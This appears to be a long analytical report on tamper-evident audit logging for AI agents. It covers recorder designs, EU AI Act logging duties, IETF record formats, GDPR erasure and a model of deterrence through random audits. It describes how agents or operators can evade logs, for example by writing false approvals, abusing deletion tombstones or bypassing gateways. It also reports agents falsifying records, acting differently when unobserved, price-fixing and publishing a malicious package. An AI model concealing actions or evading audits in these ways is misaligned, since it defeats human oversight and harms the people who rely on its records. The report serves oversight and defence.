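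A recorder inside the agent's process is the easiest to install and to defeat. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents keep a simple log file that a malicious tool or add-on can overwrite. The paper recommends that only the runtime, the software that runs the agent, be able to write to the log. That would stop an agent from editing old entries, but not from sending the recorder false ones, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

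An example from Surapani and colleagues shows how the other positions differ. A user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings. One invitation contains a line asking for the user's salary details to be sent to an outside address, and the agent tries to look them up and send them. A gateway in front of the email service receives a valid credential and an outside recipient, as it would if the user had wanted the email. The software that launched the agent has the whole sequence, including the invitation. But if a subagent contacts the email service directly, that software may record nothing, while the service still receives the message.

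Surapani and colleagues discuss where to block an action, but a recorder placed at the same point receives the same information. An investigator would want the launching software's log to explain the email and the service's log to prove it was sent.

Figuera's signed receipts are the most developed method of recording actions at the service that receives them. In tests on a laptop, the service needed about 0.45 milliseconds of processor time to create a receipt, and the agent's owner needed about 0.28 milliseconds to check one. The tests used a simulated public log, so these times exclude network delays. Each receipt is 467 bytes, regardless of the action's size.

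Receipts have two weaknesses besides the lack of services willing to issue them. A service that colludes with the operator can sign a false receipt, but a real transaction often involves several services, so a receipt that none of the others corroborate would look suspicious. The public log's operator could also withhold receipts. If it returned ten when twenty exist, each of the ten would still pass every check. An owner who needs the full set has to download the whole log or have services send their receipts to several logs.

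### Protected memory

Some processors can run a program in a sealed region, called a trusted execution environment, that the machine's operating system cannot read. The processor measures the code loaded there and signs a report with a key that traces back to the chip's maker. In a procedure called remote attestation, an outsider compares the measurement with that of an approved program. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) cautions that the result depends partly on trust in the hardware vendor.

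Attestation can verify claims that signed software records alone cannot. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) gives the example of an operator with a regulatory duty who claims to run a particular audited model on particular hardware. The signed log may match the claim, but the software whose integrity is in doubt filled in every field.

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes Omega, a system that builds its log entries in protected memory. The entries record when agents start and stop, the tasks assigned to them, their calls to tools and other agents, and policy decisions. Users can verify that a log came from a genuine copy of Omega running on genuine hardware.

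Protected hardware will run whatever code it receives, as *AI Identity* (2026) points out, so somebody has to read the approved program and confirm that it records what it should. The operator could presumably also delete the end of a finished log from its own disk undetected, unless someone outside holds a recent hash of the log.

### Halo-record

Brian Kuan's halo-record is an open-source recorder that runs inside the agent. A developer adds one line of Python, and the package writes the agent's tool calls, model calls, data access and approvals to a hash-chained file, according to Help Net Security's *Halo-record*. It can also import records from gateways and other logging tools. Anyone can check the chain without a key or the vendor's permission.

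The package stores hashes and redacted summaries instead of raw inputs. It redacts text that matches common patterns for passwords and personal data, so an unusual secret could probably end up in a file meant for customers.

Kuan's package is intended for vendors whose customers ask what an agent did with their data. He told Help Net Security that handing over your own logs and asking for trust "breaks the oldest rule in assurance". The package doesn't avoid this problem by itself because, according to the article, a chain the vendor holds cannot prove that every record was written. The vendor can delete a day's entries and recompute the chain.

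The proposed remedy is an outside witness that periodically stores the number of records and the latest hash. Kuan plans to fund the project by running such a service, so he has a commercial interest in arguing for an outside witness, but he is right that a witness run by the vendor proves nothing to a customer.

An outside witness solves only part of the problem, though. If it stored the count on Tuesday evening, the vendor can't delete Tuesday's records on Wednesday. But the witness can't detect an action that the package never recorded, such as one the agent took through a script that didn't load the package. Zhao's proof rules out the complete solution that the article presents, because the witness holds only a count and a hash of entries the vendor chose to write.

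### Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, address disputes in which neither side will accept the other's log server. Their recorder intercepts an agent's tool calls and writes an event with eight fields for each. For the subagent's look-up in the invoice example, the fields might contain:

| Field | Entry for the look-up |
|---|---|
| Intent | The model proposes a search for the supplier's bank account |
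| Policy evaluation | The rule on web searches allows it; version of the rule |
| Human approval | None |
| Execution | The exact request the software sent |
| Effects | The page that came back, with the account number |
| Context provenance | Hashes of the sources the subagent had used; whether this was a test or live system |
| Code provenance | Versions of the subagent and its tools |
| Delegation provenance | The checking agent, the hash of the event in which it started the subagent, and the authority it passed on |

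The last field would let an investigator connect the logs of two agents, even if different firms run them. *AI Identity* calls for this kind of cross-referencing whenever an agent delegates to another company's agent.

The recorder leaves out the model's reasoning. The researchers argue that reasoning traces vary between models and raise privacy concerns, and that providers' contracts may prohibit customers from logging them. These are fair reasons, but leaving out the reasoning can make an incident harder to investigate. Wijk and colleagues needed the agents' reasoning to work out what the Hugging Face attackers wanted.

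Full event contents go into separate, encrypted storage. The log itself holds short records with hashes and basic facts, linked in a hash chain and grouped into batches, typically of 100. Each batch has a Merkle root, M_t, which the recorder combines with the result for the previous batch:

R_t = H(M_t ‖ R_(t-1))

The recorder publishes a 32-byte value, R_t, and a pointer to the previous value on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain. The operator can later give an auditor the decryption keys for three events out of a thousand, and the auditor can check those three against the ledger without reading the rest.

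The ledger's advantage is that the parties don't have to agree on a witness beforehand. Bindschaedler and colleagues concede that where business partners have agreed on an auditor, an ordinary public log or time-stamping service may be cheaper and simpler. The two firms in the invoice example already have a contract, so they could name a witness in it.

In tests with 10,000 simulated events, recording one event took a median of 48 microseconds. The paper calls this added delay, but plain logging took 20 microseconds on the same machine, so the increase was about 27. Each event took up 512 bytes, compared with 272 for plain logging. Closing a batch took about 30 milliseconds, but an operator could do this in the background. Based on 100 entries on a test blockchain and assumed fees, the projected cost of publishing for 100,000 events in batches of 100 was $2.30 on a low-cost network and $6,885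 on the main Ethereum network.

For the tamper tests, the researchers attacked a 10,000-event log at ten positions for each kind of attack:

| Attack | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | Chain, trees and public ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an event | 90% detected | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap the order of events | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Present a second version of the history | 0% | 0% | 100% |

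The chain missed tampering only at the last event, which no later event covers. There were no false alarms. The bottom row matters most in a dispute with an operator. The chain detected only crude edits, in which the attacker left the later hashes unchanged. If an operator recomputed those hashes, as the checking firm's employee could, only the ledger would expose it.

The structured fields also made the log easier to search. In one staged attack, a text search of the plain log for safety checks returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search of the structured fields returned just that one. This probably overstates the benefit, because the researchers wrote both the attack and the queries, and compared their system with a bare log instead of a commercial monitoring tool.

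Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not a goal. An action that bypasses the recorder leaves no trace, and the log alone cannot reveal that someone suppressed an event within a batch. The ledger doesn't store the events, so if the operator loses or withholds the contents, an outsider can prove that a log existed but not what was in it.

### Recording before acting

In *Bounded Agents*, Muruaga (2026) requires each action to be recorded before an agent can take it. A gateway outside the model receives each tool call and checks six conditions, such as whether the agent has permission and whether a person has approved a high-impact action. One condition requires the gateway to store an entry as evidence before letting the call proceed, and the gateway refuses the call if it cannot reach the evidence store. The entry contains the action, the agent, its permissions, the policy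 version, the decision and the hash of the previous entry.

Software that acts before it logs can crash in between and leave, say, a payment with no record. Muruaga prevents this by logging first. He concludes that the audit trail is complete, because "no executed action lacks evidence".

The conclusion holds only for actions that pass through the gateway, and it depends on Muruaga's assumption that nobody has compromised the gateway or the store. He describes the gateway as the single point through which actions execute, but that depends on the network around the agent. If an agent can run commands on a machine with an open internet connection, it can start a script that contacts a service directly. The gateway might log the command that started the script, but not the hundreds of requests the script could then send. An operator who wants a complete trail therefore has to block every route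 except the one through the gateway.

Even that might not have been enough at OpenAI, where a gateway in front of the package store might have logged the agents' messages as ordinary file uploads.

Recording an action before it happens also means that the entry proves only that the gateway allowed the action, not that it succeeded. If the bank rejects a payment after the gateway has allowed it, the trail still lists a payment that never happened. To record the outcome, the gateway would need to add a second entry with the bank's reply.

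Muruaga also claims that nobody can remove an entry undetected. But when he describes the hash chain, he makes an exception for entries at the end, and recommends both append-only storage and regular publication of the latest hash.

Muruaga's tests of the design included 99 scenarios with two to eight hand-overs, and in some the evidence store was unavailable or failed partway through a session. The gateway made the expected decision in all 99. In a separate test, it refused an agent's attempt to act while the store was down. Muruaga wrote the tests himself, and all those he describes submit the action to the gateway, so they could not reveal an action that bypassed it.

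On an otherwise idle laptop, the six checks together took a median of 0.05 milliseconds, and at least 0.24 milliseconds in the slowest 1% of cases. These figures exclude network delays and the time taken to write to the evidence store, which the design requires. The real delay is therefore unknown, but it is probably at least one network round trip per action.

Agents' completion rate on ordinary tasks also fell under Muruaga's conditions, by 8.6 percentage points when the test simulated human approvals and by 13.9 points when the gateway refused any action that needed approval. The permission rules probably caused this loss, so a gateway that only kept records should avoid it.

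### Cost, delay and outages

The computing and storage that outside recorders need are a weak objection to them. At 512 bytes each, 100,000 events take up about 51 megabytes, although the full contents of the agents' work would need far more. A stronger objection, which applies to Figuera's receipts, is that the service does the work while its customers get most of the benefit. A service that handles 1,000 calls a second would spend almost half of one processor core's time on receipts.

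A recorder can run in protected memory without the language model running there too. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls adapting protected hardware to language models "a significant engineering challenge", partly because the models need so much memory. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest protecting only the gateway for tool calls, which is a much smaller program, but they have not built this.

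Recording in the background reduces the delay. Omega batches its log entries, and Figuera lets a service answer the agent before submitting the receipt. But an intruder or a crash may destroy an entry before it is safely stored. It seems best to make the agent wait until payments, deletions and messages to outsiders are recorded, and to record simple look-ups in the background. Surapani and colleagues recommend a similar division for approvals.

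Under Muruaga's rule, an outage of the evidence store stops every agent that depends on it. With the Agent Flight Recorder, agents carry on when the ledger is unavailable, but the period during which somebody could rewrite the log lengthens until the connection returns. Stopping is clearly better for an agent that moves money, but for one that passes on emergency calls, it could do more harm than a missing entry. A spare store would remove much of this risk, and agents could still refuse to act if both stores were down.

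A central recorder also collects sensitive data in one place. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* advises operators to log selectively and to control who can read the logs. Encrypting each event separately, as the Agent Flight Recorder does, limits what an auditor receives, but whoever holds the master key can still read everything.

### Protection against the operator

The remaining objection is that the operator usually runs the recorder. The designs differ a good deal in how well they answer it:

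| Design | Operator rewrites an old entry | Operator never records an action | Operator withholds the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halo-record alone | Undetected | Undetected | No other copy |
| Halo-record with an outside witness | Detected, once the witness has stored a later hash | Undetected | The witness can prove that records existed |
| Agent Flight Recorder | Detected, once the batch is on the ledger | Undetected | The ledger proves that records existed |
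| Bounded Agents | Undetected, unless an outsider holds the latest hash | Undetected | No other copy |
| Signed receipts from the receiving service | Detected | Detected, for services that issue receipts | The agent's owner can read the receipts anyway |
| Recorder in protected memory | Detected, if an outsider holds a recent hash | Prevented only if every action has to pass through the protected program | No other copy |

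Signed receipts are the strongest design in this comparison because the receiving service does not need the operator's co-operation. But they protect the agent's owner against the firm that hosts the agent, and in the invoice example the owner and the host are the same party. Each receipt can be read only with the private key that matches a public key in the agent's access token. The checking firm deployed the subagent, so the token would normally carry the firm's key, and the company could not read the receipts.

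A contract could require the firm to put the company's key in the token for each job it does for the company. If the subagent then searched the paid directory, the company would directly receive a signed record of the search. An ordinary website would not issue such a record.

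## EU logging duties and a draft record format for agents

No law requires the checking firm to use any of these recorders. The EU's AI Act requires some organisations to log what their AI systems do, but it leaves most of the detail to technical standards, which are late.

### What the Act requires

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) applies its logging rules only to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including recruitment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Annex I covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. Neither annex covers paying a supplier's invoice, so the Act would not require any agent in the invoice example to keep a log.

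Under Article 12, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and events that the system's provider and deployer need for monitoring. The provider is the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and markets or uses it under its own name. The deployer uses the system in its work.

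Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Other laws, particularly data protection law, can change that minimum. Financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires of them.

The Act specifies what a log must contain for only one use, remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a police database. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. For every other high-risk use, the provider decides which events are relevant.

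None of these articles requires tamper-evidence. They do not mention hashes, signatures or protection against editing, so a provider that keeps an ordinary, editable file for six months appears to comply. The Act's article on cybersecurity requires resilience against outsiders who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. That might cover an intruder who edits the log, but hardly the operator's own staff. The rules for US brokers are much stricter about tampering. The EU's approach makes some sense for a product-safety law aimed mainly at finding faulty systems, but it gives little help to a customer who distrusts the operator.

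### New dates and late standards

The logging duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for these systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to National Law Review, the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original date.

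Systems already on the market on those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A provider could therefore sell a recruitment agent in November 2027, leave its design alone, and never have to meet the logging duties. Developers often replace the language model inside an agent, so much of the exemption's effect on agents will depend on whether regulators treat that as a significant change.

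The amendment's preamble cites delays in preparing standards as one reason compliance had become harder than expected. The standards matter because the law presumes that a system built to an official European standard meets the corresponding requirement. The two that deal with logging are ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for AI systems, and prEN 18229-1, a European one that also covers transparency and human oversight. The "pr" marks a draft European standard, and *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) still cited the standard as prEN 18229-1 in August.

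### When one company's agent calls another's

Suppose the company also has an agent that ranks job applicants, a high-risk use, and that this agent asks the checking firm's agent to confirm each applicant's degree. If the company built the ranking agent itself, it is both provider and deployer, and it must log the requests and the answers. It has no duty to keep the record of how the checking firm's subagent reached an answer, because the checking firm controls that record.

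The checking firm's own duties depend on what it sells its agent for. If it markets the agent for recruitment, the agent may be high-risk too, and the firm would then have to keep logs. If it sells a general look-up service, Article 12 does not apply to it.

Article 25(4) partly closes this gap. The provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies a tool or service for it must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The agreement could cover access to logs, though the text does not mention it. The 2026 amendment made breaches of this paragraph punishable by a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

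This is the Act's most useful provision for chains of agents, because it applies to suppliers whose own systems are not high-risk. It works badly when an agent chooses a supplier while working, because no written agreement exists yet. A careful provider would have to restrict its agent to services with which it had already signed an agreement. The provision also exempts most free and open-source tools.

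### The Agent Audit Trail format

The Act does not prescribe a log format. Raza Sharif, of the security company CyberSecAI, proposed one in March 2026 as an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the IETF. He revised it in August.

Every record in Sharif's format has twelve mandatory fields. Two give the record's identifier and time. Three give the agent's identifier, software version and "trust level", which runs from L0 (no verified identity) to L4. One identifies the session, a single run of the agent. Four give the action's type, details and outcome, and whether the recorder wrote the entry before, during or after the action. The last two contain the identifier and hash of the previous record. Sharif defines the trust levels in another of his drafts, so a company that adopts the format also has to adopt part of that draft.

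There are seven types of action:

| Type | When the recorder logs it | In the invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| lifecycle | An agent starts, stops or changes its configuration | The paying agent begins its session |
| delegation | An agent gives work to another agent | The checking agent starts the subagent |
| tool_call | An agent uses an outside tool | The subagent searches the web |
| tool_response | The tool replies | The page with the wrong account number comes back |
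| decision | An agent makes a choice by itself | The paying agent approves the payment |
| escalation | An agent refers a matter to a person or a higher authority | None, though the new account would have been a good reason |
| error | Something fails | None |

The checking agent's hand-over to the subagent, which the firm's software failed to log in one version of the invoice example, might look like this (the values are invented, and I have shortened the identifiers and hashes):

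```
{
  "record_id": "3d0f...",
  "timestamp": "2026-10-05T09:14:02.310Z",
  "agent_id": "urn:agent:checker.checking-firm.example",
  "agent_version": "3.2.0",
  "session_id": "8b41...",
  "action_type": "delegation",
  "action_detail": {
    "delegate_agent_id": "urn:agent:lookup.checking-firm.example",
    "delegate_trust_level": "L2",
    "task_description_hash": "c19e..."
  },
  "outcome": "success",
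  "trust_level": "L2",
  "record_phase": "pre_execution",
  "parent_record_id": "1f7a...",
  "prev_hash": "a904...",
  "recording_component": "urn:gateway:checking-firm.example",
  "signature": "Qk7x..."
}
```

The last two fields are optional, except that the format requires "recording_component" whenever something other than the agent writes the record. An investigator with this entry would at least know that a subagent existed and which one it was.

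The record does not identify the finance manager, the company or the paying agent. Sharif's format has no field for the originating principal, and a delegation record names only the agent that hands over the work and the one that receives it. If an agent splits its work into parallel runs, the delegation record must refer to each new session, but the new session need not refer back. An investigator who begins with the subagent's log may therefore find no link to the session that created it. The format lets firms add their own fields to the action details, so two firms could agree on one for the principal, but a shared format is supposed to make such agreements unnecessary.

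In this record, "success" means only that the agent had permission, as it does in the entries Muruaga's gateway writes in advance. The record would still show "success" after the subagent returned the wrong account number.

### Hash links and signatures

Software can write the same record with its fields in a different order, which would change the hash, so the draft prescribes a standard layout for computing the hash.

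Each hash chain covers only one session, and the first record of every session has no previous hash, so a firm could delete a whole session without breaking any other chain. Sharif recommends keeping each session's final hash in a separate append-only system, which would expose the deletion if someone other than the firm ran that system.

Signatures are optional, and Sharif estimates that they add roughly two milliseconds per record. One passage of the draft recommends that an independent recorder sign with its own key, but another accepts only records signed with the agent's key. Using the recorder's key is better, because a misled or compromised agent could sign false entries.

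The August version also requires high-risk systems to write a record before an agent moves money, changes outside data or delegates work, and another afterwards with the result. This resembles Muruaga's rule of recording before acting, but the recorder supplies its own writing times, which a checker cannot confirm from the log. In Sharif's worked example, a £500 payment, the "after" record has a timestamp 890 milliseconds before the payment finished, because timestamps show when the event happened, not when the record was written. A stamp from an outside time-stamping service would prove the order, but the draft makes it optional, and Sharif estimates that each request takes 50 to 200 milliseconds.

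### Self-recording and independent recording

Sharif's first version did not cover who writes the log. The August version lets agents at the two lowest trust levels write their own records and recommends an independent recorder, such as a gateway, for agents at higher levels. The first record of each session should state which arrangement applies. This addition is useful because readers can tell immediately how much to trust the log.

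Sharif's definition of "independent" is loose, though. He argues that an independent recorder "has no incentive to omit or alter records", but in his example the same company, Acme, runs both the payment agent and the gateway that records its actions. Acme would have an incentive to change the records if the payment went wrong. In an appendix, he describes a better safeguard, a second, append-only copy of the log that someone other than the agent's operator should control. He gives a compliance team and an outside auditor as examples, but only the auditor would satisfy a customer in a dispute.

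### Errors about the Act

Sharif presents the format partly as a way to comply with Article 12, but the draft is unreliable on the law. Both versions give 2 August 2026 as the date the Act applies in full, although the second appeared more than three weeks after the postponement took effect. Sharif says Article 12 requires following recognised standards, which it does not, and sets a six-month retention period, which is in Articles 19 and 26(6). His compliance checklist cites a fourth paragraph of Article 12, which has only three, and presents the minimum contents for biometric logs as if they applied to every high-risk system. The format may still be useful, but a company should not treat following it as proof of compliance.

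### From the user's request to the result

Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, begin with how to connect an outcome to the original request, the question Sharif's format handles worst. They work at the telecoms company Ericsson and the German research institute Fraunhofer SIT. In their example, a user asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. Without linked records, the user cannot tell which of the three agents was at fault.

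The draft format has four types of record. Interaction records contain the user's requests and approvals, and action records describe what happened at the service that carried out a request. Delegation records show who passed which authority to whom. Authorisation transition records track changes in permission, such as an approval halfway through a job. All four share a trace identifier that is passed along with the work, and each refers to the event before it. In the sample action record, separate fields identify the agent, the person it acted for, and the whole delegation chain.

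In the invoice example, the manager's instruction would be an interaction record, and everything the paying agent, the checking agent and the subagent did would have the same trace identifier. The subagent's search could then be traced to her instruction, provided the checking firm passed the identifier on and kept its records.

The September version adds an option that would help the company more, letting each agent send its records to its partner's store over the connection they already use. Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that this places more trust in each operator than an independent store would. The company would still have to trust what the checking firm writes, but it would have its own copy from the first day, which the employee's later edit would not change.

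The researchers acknowledge that their design does not handle a service that refuses to record what happened, or operators who all collude. It is also much less finished than Sharif's format:

| | Agent Audit Trail | Auditing architecture |
|---|---|---|
| What it specifies | Exact fields and rules for computing hashes | Roles and types of record, with placeholder field names |
| Originating principal | No field | Named in action records |
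| Link between agents | The delegation record names the next agent | Shared trace identifier and references to earlier events |
| Protection against changes | Hash chain within each session, optional signatures | Registration of important records in an outside append-only log |
| Latest version | 19 August 2026 | 7 September 2026 |
| Expires | 19 February 2027 | 11 March 2027 |

Both are individual drafts that the IETF has not adopted, and either could lapse. Sharif labels his as intended for the standards track, but the label reflects only his own aim. Kühlewind and Birkholz published their first version in May as *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*. That month, in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) asked the IETF for a meeting on the subject, which would have included a draft charter for a working group. The IETF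 declined on 6 July. Companies that want a common format soon will probably have to agree on one among themselves, and it would be sensible to take Sharif's hash rules and add the trace identifier and the principal from the other draft.

### Permanent records and the right to erasure

An append-only log is meant to keep everything, but Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people have their personal data erased, for example when an organisation no longer needs it. In the invoice example, the manager's name is personal data, and so is the supplier's bank account number if she is a sole trader.

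The right does not apply to data that an organisation must keep by law or needs for a legal claim, so neither firm would have to erase record 3 while they argue over the €4,800. The conflict mostly concerns the thousands of other look-ups that the checking firm logs in case one is disputed.

Both drafts would largely keep personal content out of the log. Sharif forbids raw inputs and outputs in his records and allows only their hashes. A firm that wants the contents must store them in a separate system, where it can delete them without changing the log. Kühlewind and Birkholz also want formats that let the log hold a hash of a conversation while the text is stored elsewhere.

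A hash of personal data can still be personal data, because the GDPR covers any information about a person identifiable by means reasonably likely to be used. Sharif notes that a hash "cannot be reversed to recover the original data", but anyone who can guess the input can hash the guess and compare, as with the commercial payment log discussed earlier. For payments up to €10,000, an outsider with a list of the company's 3,000 payees would have about three billion combinations of payee and amount to try, which a modern graphics card can test in seconds.

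A secret random number in each hash would prevent this, but Sharif's format uses plain hashes. The random number would also let the firm erase data without breaking the chain, because once the firm destroys both the content and the random number, nobody can learn anything from the remaining hash.

Whether a hash counts as personal data can also depend on who holds it. In a 2025 case about the Single Resolution Board, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that data with the names replaced by codes need not be personal data for a recipient who cannot identify the people. An outside witness that stores only the latest hash of a long log is therefore probably not holding personal data, but the checking firm is, because it has the customer list.

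### Deleting a record from a chain

If a record itself must be deleted, Sharif replaces it with a "tombstone" that keeps the old record's identifier, time and links, and gives the reason for the deletion. Because the tombstone's contents don't match the hash in the next record, it also stores the original record's hash, which the checking software accepts in place of a match.

This makes it easy to hide evidence. The employee who wanted to change the account number in record 3 could instead replace the record with a tombstone that cites the GDPR. The next record already contains the hash the tombstone needs, so the chain would still pass verification. The tombstone keeps the old record's signature, but no one can check it because the text it covered is gone. A firm could prevent this by requiring a second signature on every tombstone, from its data protection officer or an outside witness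 who has seen the erasure request.

Sharif also recommends that the tombstone keep any hash the record had of its complete original content, to prove that the content existed. This is hard to reconcile with his statement that a tombstone removes all personal data, because he tells firms to look for personal data "even in hashed form" when they respond to erasure requests.

An investigator loses a lot of information in either case. If only the hash remains, the company could confirm that the account number it received was the one the subagent returned, because it still has the number to test against the hash. It could not find out which web page the number came from unless somebody had kept a copy of the page, because a hash can only confirm or rule out a candidate the investigator already has. A tombstone shows only that an action of a certain type took place at a certain time.

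Hashing is least suitable for biometric identification, the one use for which the Act specifies what a log must contain. Article 12 requires the log to record the input data that produced a match, and a hash of a face image does not contain the image. Sharif's checklist includes a hash for the input data and a pseudonym for the person who verified the match. A man arrested because of a false match would need the image itself to show that the face was not his.

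## Whether checking the records deters misconduct

Logs can prevent misconduct even if a company never opens them, as long as an agent might be checked and would lose something by being caught. In October 2026 the economists Joshua Gans and Richard Holden published a working paper on when this works, *When does randomized oversight align AI agents that can conceal?* Its result comes from a theoretical model.

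### Breaking a rule and hiding it

Market Business News' *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* describes a model with two players, a provider and an agent. The provider sets the agent's objective, which determines what the agent gains and loses by its actions, and chooses when to inspect its work. The agent can take an authorised path or an unauthorised one. If it takes the unauthorised path, it can also put effort into making the violation harder to detect.

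In simplified form, breaking a rule costs the agent:

effort of hiding + (chance of an audit × chance that the audit finds the evidence × penalty)

The agent breaks the rule if it gains more than this.

Suppose a provider scores its paying agents in points, and requires them to get a person's confirmation before paying a new account. Skipping the confirmation saves time, which is worth 8, 12, 20 or 40 points depending on the job. There are 100 agents in each of these four groups, and an agent caught skipping loses 100 points. It can skip the step in three ways (all the numbers in this example are invented):

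| How the agent skips the confirmation | Effort of hiding | Chance that an audit finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Openly | 0 points | 100% |
| Leaves the missing approval out of its log | 4 points | 50% |
| Writes a false approval and adjusts the entries around it | 12 points | 10% |

If the provider audits 10% of runs, skipping openly costs an average of 10 points, leaving out the approval costs 4 + 5 = 9, and falsifying it costs 12 + 1 = 13. The agents with 8 points to gain follow the rule, and the other 300 leave the approval out. The same calculation for other audit rates gives:

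| Runs audited | Cheapest way to break the rule | Agents that break it | Caught | Not caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Openly, 5 points | 400 | 20 | 380 |
| 10% | Leave out the approval, 9 points | 300 | 15 | 285 |
| 30% | Falsify the approval, 15 points | 200 | 6 | 194 |
| 100% | Falsify the approval, 22 points | 100 | 10 | 90 |

The paper's main result is that more audits deter some agents, but those that still break the rule hide it more thoroughly. Raising the audit rate from 5% to 30% halves the violations but reduces the number caught by 70%, so a provider that counted only the cases it caught would overestimate how much violations had fallen.

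Even if the provider audits every run, 100 agents still break the rule. The provider could deter them with a larger penalty. At a 10% audit rate, a penalty above 2,800 points would be enough, because a tenth of the falsified approvals still leave evidence. If falsifying left no evidence, an agent would lose 12 points by doing it, whatever the penalty, and the 200 agents with 20 or 40 points to gain would keep doing it.

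If the agents could not access the recorder, trying to hide a violation would achieve nothing. With the original 100-point penalty, auditing half the runs would then make the average penalty for a violation 50 points, which would deter all four groups.

### Whether AI agents fit the model

Market Business News lists three conditions under which infrequent random audits deter every type of agent in the model. Evidence of a violation must survive attempts to conceal it, the agent must not learn before acting whether it will be audited, and the provider must be able to set strong enough penalties.

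*Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) models the July 2026 intrusion separately and also emphasises preserving evidence. In its model, putting the record out of the agents' reach works whatever the agents believe about their chance of being caught. Fear of detection alone is less dependable, because agents that watch others attack for days without consequence would come to expect none. The agreement between the two models is somewhat reassuring, but both rest on assumptions about how agents choose.

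Audits of stored records are easier to keep secret than live checks. *Blindfold* (Zhu, Zuo and Sun, 2026) gave gpt-4.1-mini, an older OpenAI model, planted instructions to attempt a forbidden action unless it saw an audit notice. In one test, it made the attempt 7.5 percentage points more often when there was no notice. Hiding the notice removed this difference, but a silent check still slowed the system down, and the timestamps on the tools' replies revealed the delay. The paper did not establish that a real model would exploit that delay. If the provider picks which records to audit after the action is complete, the agent has nothing to detect, but any payment it made has already gone through.

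Penalties are harder to arrange, because only whoever sets the agent's objective can build a penalty into it, usually in training. The company in the invoice example probably rents its paying agent from a developer. It can give the agent instructions or replace it, but neither would lower the agent's score on its objective. Economic models also usually cap the penalty. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026), which models people who game a selection test, caps it because the law limits what a firm can impose, and because without a cap the firm could audit almost nobody and threaten an enormous penalty.

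The penalty for an AI agent caught cheating may be capped very low. Gans and Holden consider a task that cannot be solved, for which the agent gets credit only for completion. Suppose completion earns 100 points, an audit catches 30% of cheats, and an agent caught cheating only loses the reward. Cheating then earns 70 points on average, and stopping earns none. Gans and Holden propose giving credit for recognising that the task cannot be completed safely. That credit would have to exceed 70 points in this example, but then an agent with a 60% chance of solving a task honestly would also do better to give up. The provider therefore needs to know which tasks are impossible. Wijk and colleagues point out that this is not always easy to establish for the software flaws in ExploitGym.

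All three conditions rest on the assumption that agents weigh gains against risks. Researchers at Harvard Business School had 20 commercial models each run a simulated vending machine business for a year, with instructions to maximise profit. Some agents denied valid refunds, invented company policies and fixed prices with competitors. Eugene Soltes, the first author, said in the Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026) that the misconduct "was deliberately done by agents to maximize profitability". But he also found them short-sighted and biased in the ways people are. When thinking cost them money, they stopped considering refunds carefully.

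The more direct evidence counts against deterrence. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reports experiments in which a stated threat of review deterred only one of the main models tested, while simply stating the rule worked in all of them. A company should start by telling agents the rule clearly, which is cheaper than any audit. That won't always be enough, since the ExploitGym agents broke OpenAI's instruction to use only the specified flaw.

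Agents also vary in how much they hide. In the same study, Moonshot's Kimi K3 clearly explained the conflict with the rule in 84% of the episodes in which it cheated, while Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash never clearly explained it. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), agents mentioned the rule in their reasoning in 96% of the 6,743 cases in which they recommended a supplier that lacked a required certificate. For now, many agents leave a readable trail even when they misbehave. A model that calculated as Gans and Holden assume would presumably not leave one if it expected an audit.

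### What it costs to read the records

Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 in credits, or about $300 per transcript. The total includes work on the message board and repeated passes over the same transcripts, and the researchers were answering broad questions, such as what the agents were trying to achieve. Checking for one kind of violation would cost less. Still, OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and reading 20,000 transcripts at $300 each would cost $6 million.

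The analysis was unreliable despite its cost. The AI agents that did most of it wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow and often failed to highlight the most important findings. One agent reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. The researchers checked what they could and had to accept much of the rest. They believe a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that people could not have covered the material in the time available. Their classifier also missed some falsified tool calls, which suggests that the agents best at hiding misconduct are the least likely to be caught. This weakens deterrence more than random errors would.

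In the summer of 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 stored runs of its cybersecurity evaluations, a count given by Holistic AI (2026), a company that sells AI governance software. The review found three cases in which models had reached real systems. According to a commentary in SC Media, two of the affected organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything. In one case, a model had published a malicious package to a public software registry, and real machines had downloaded and run it.

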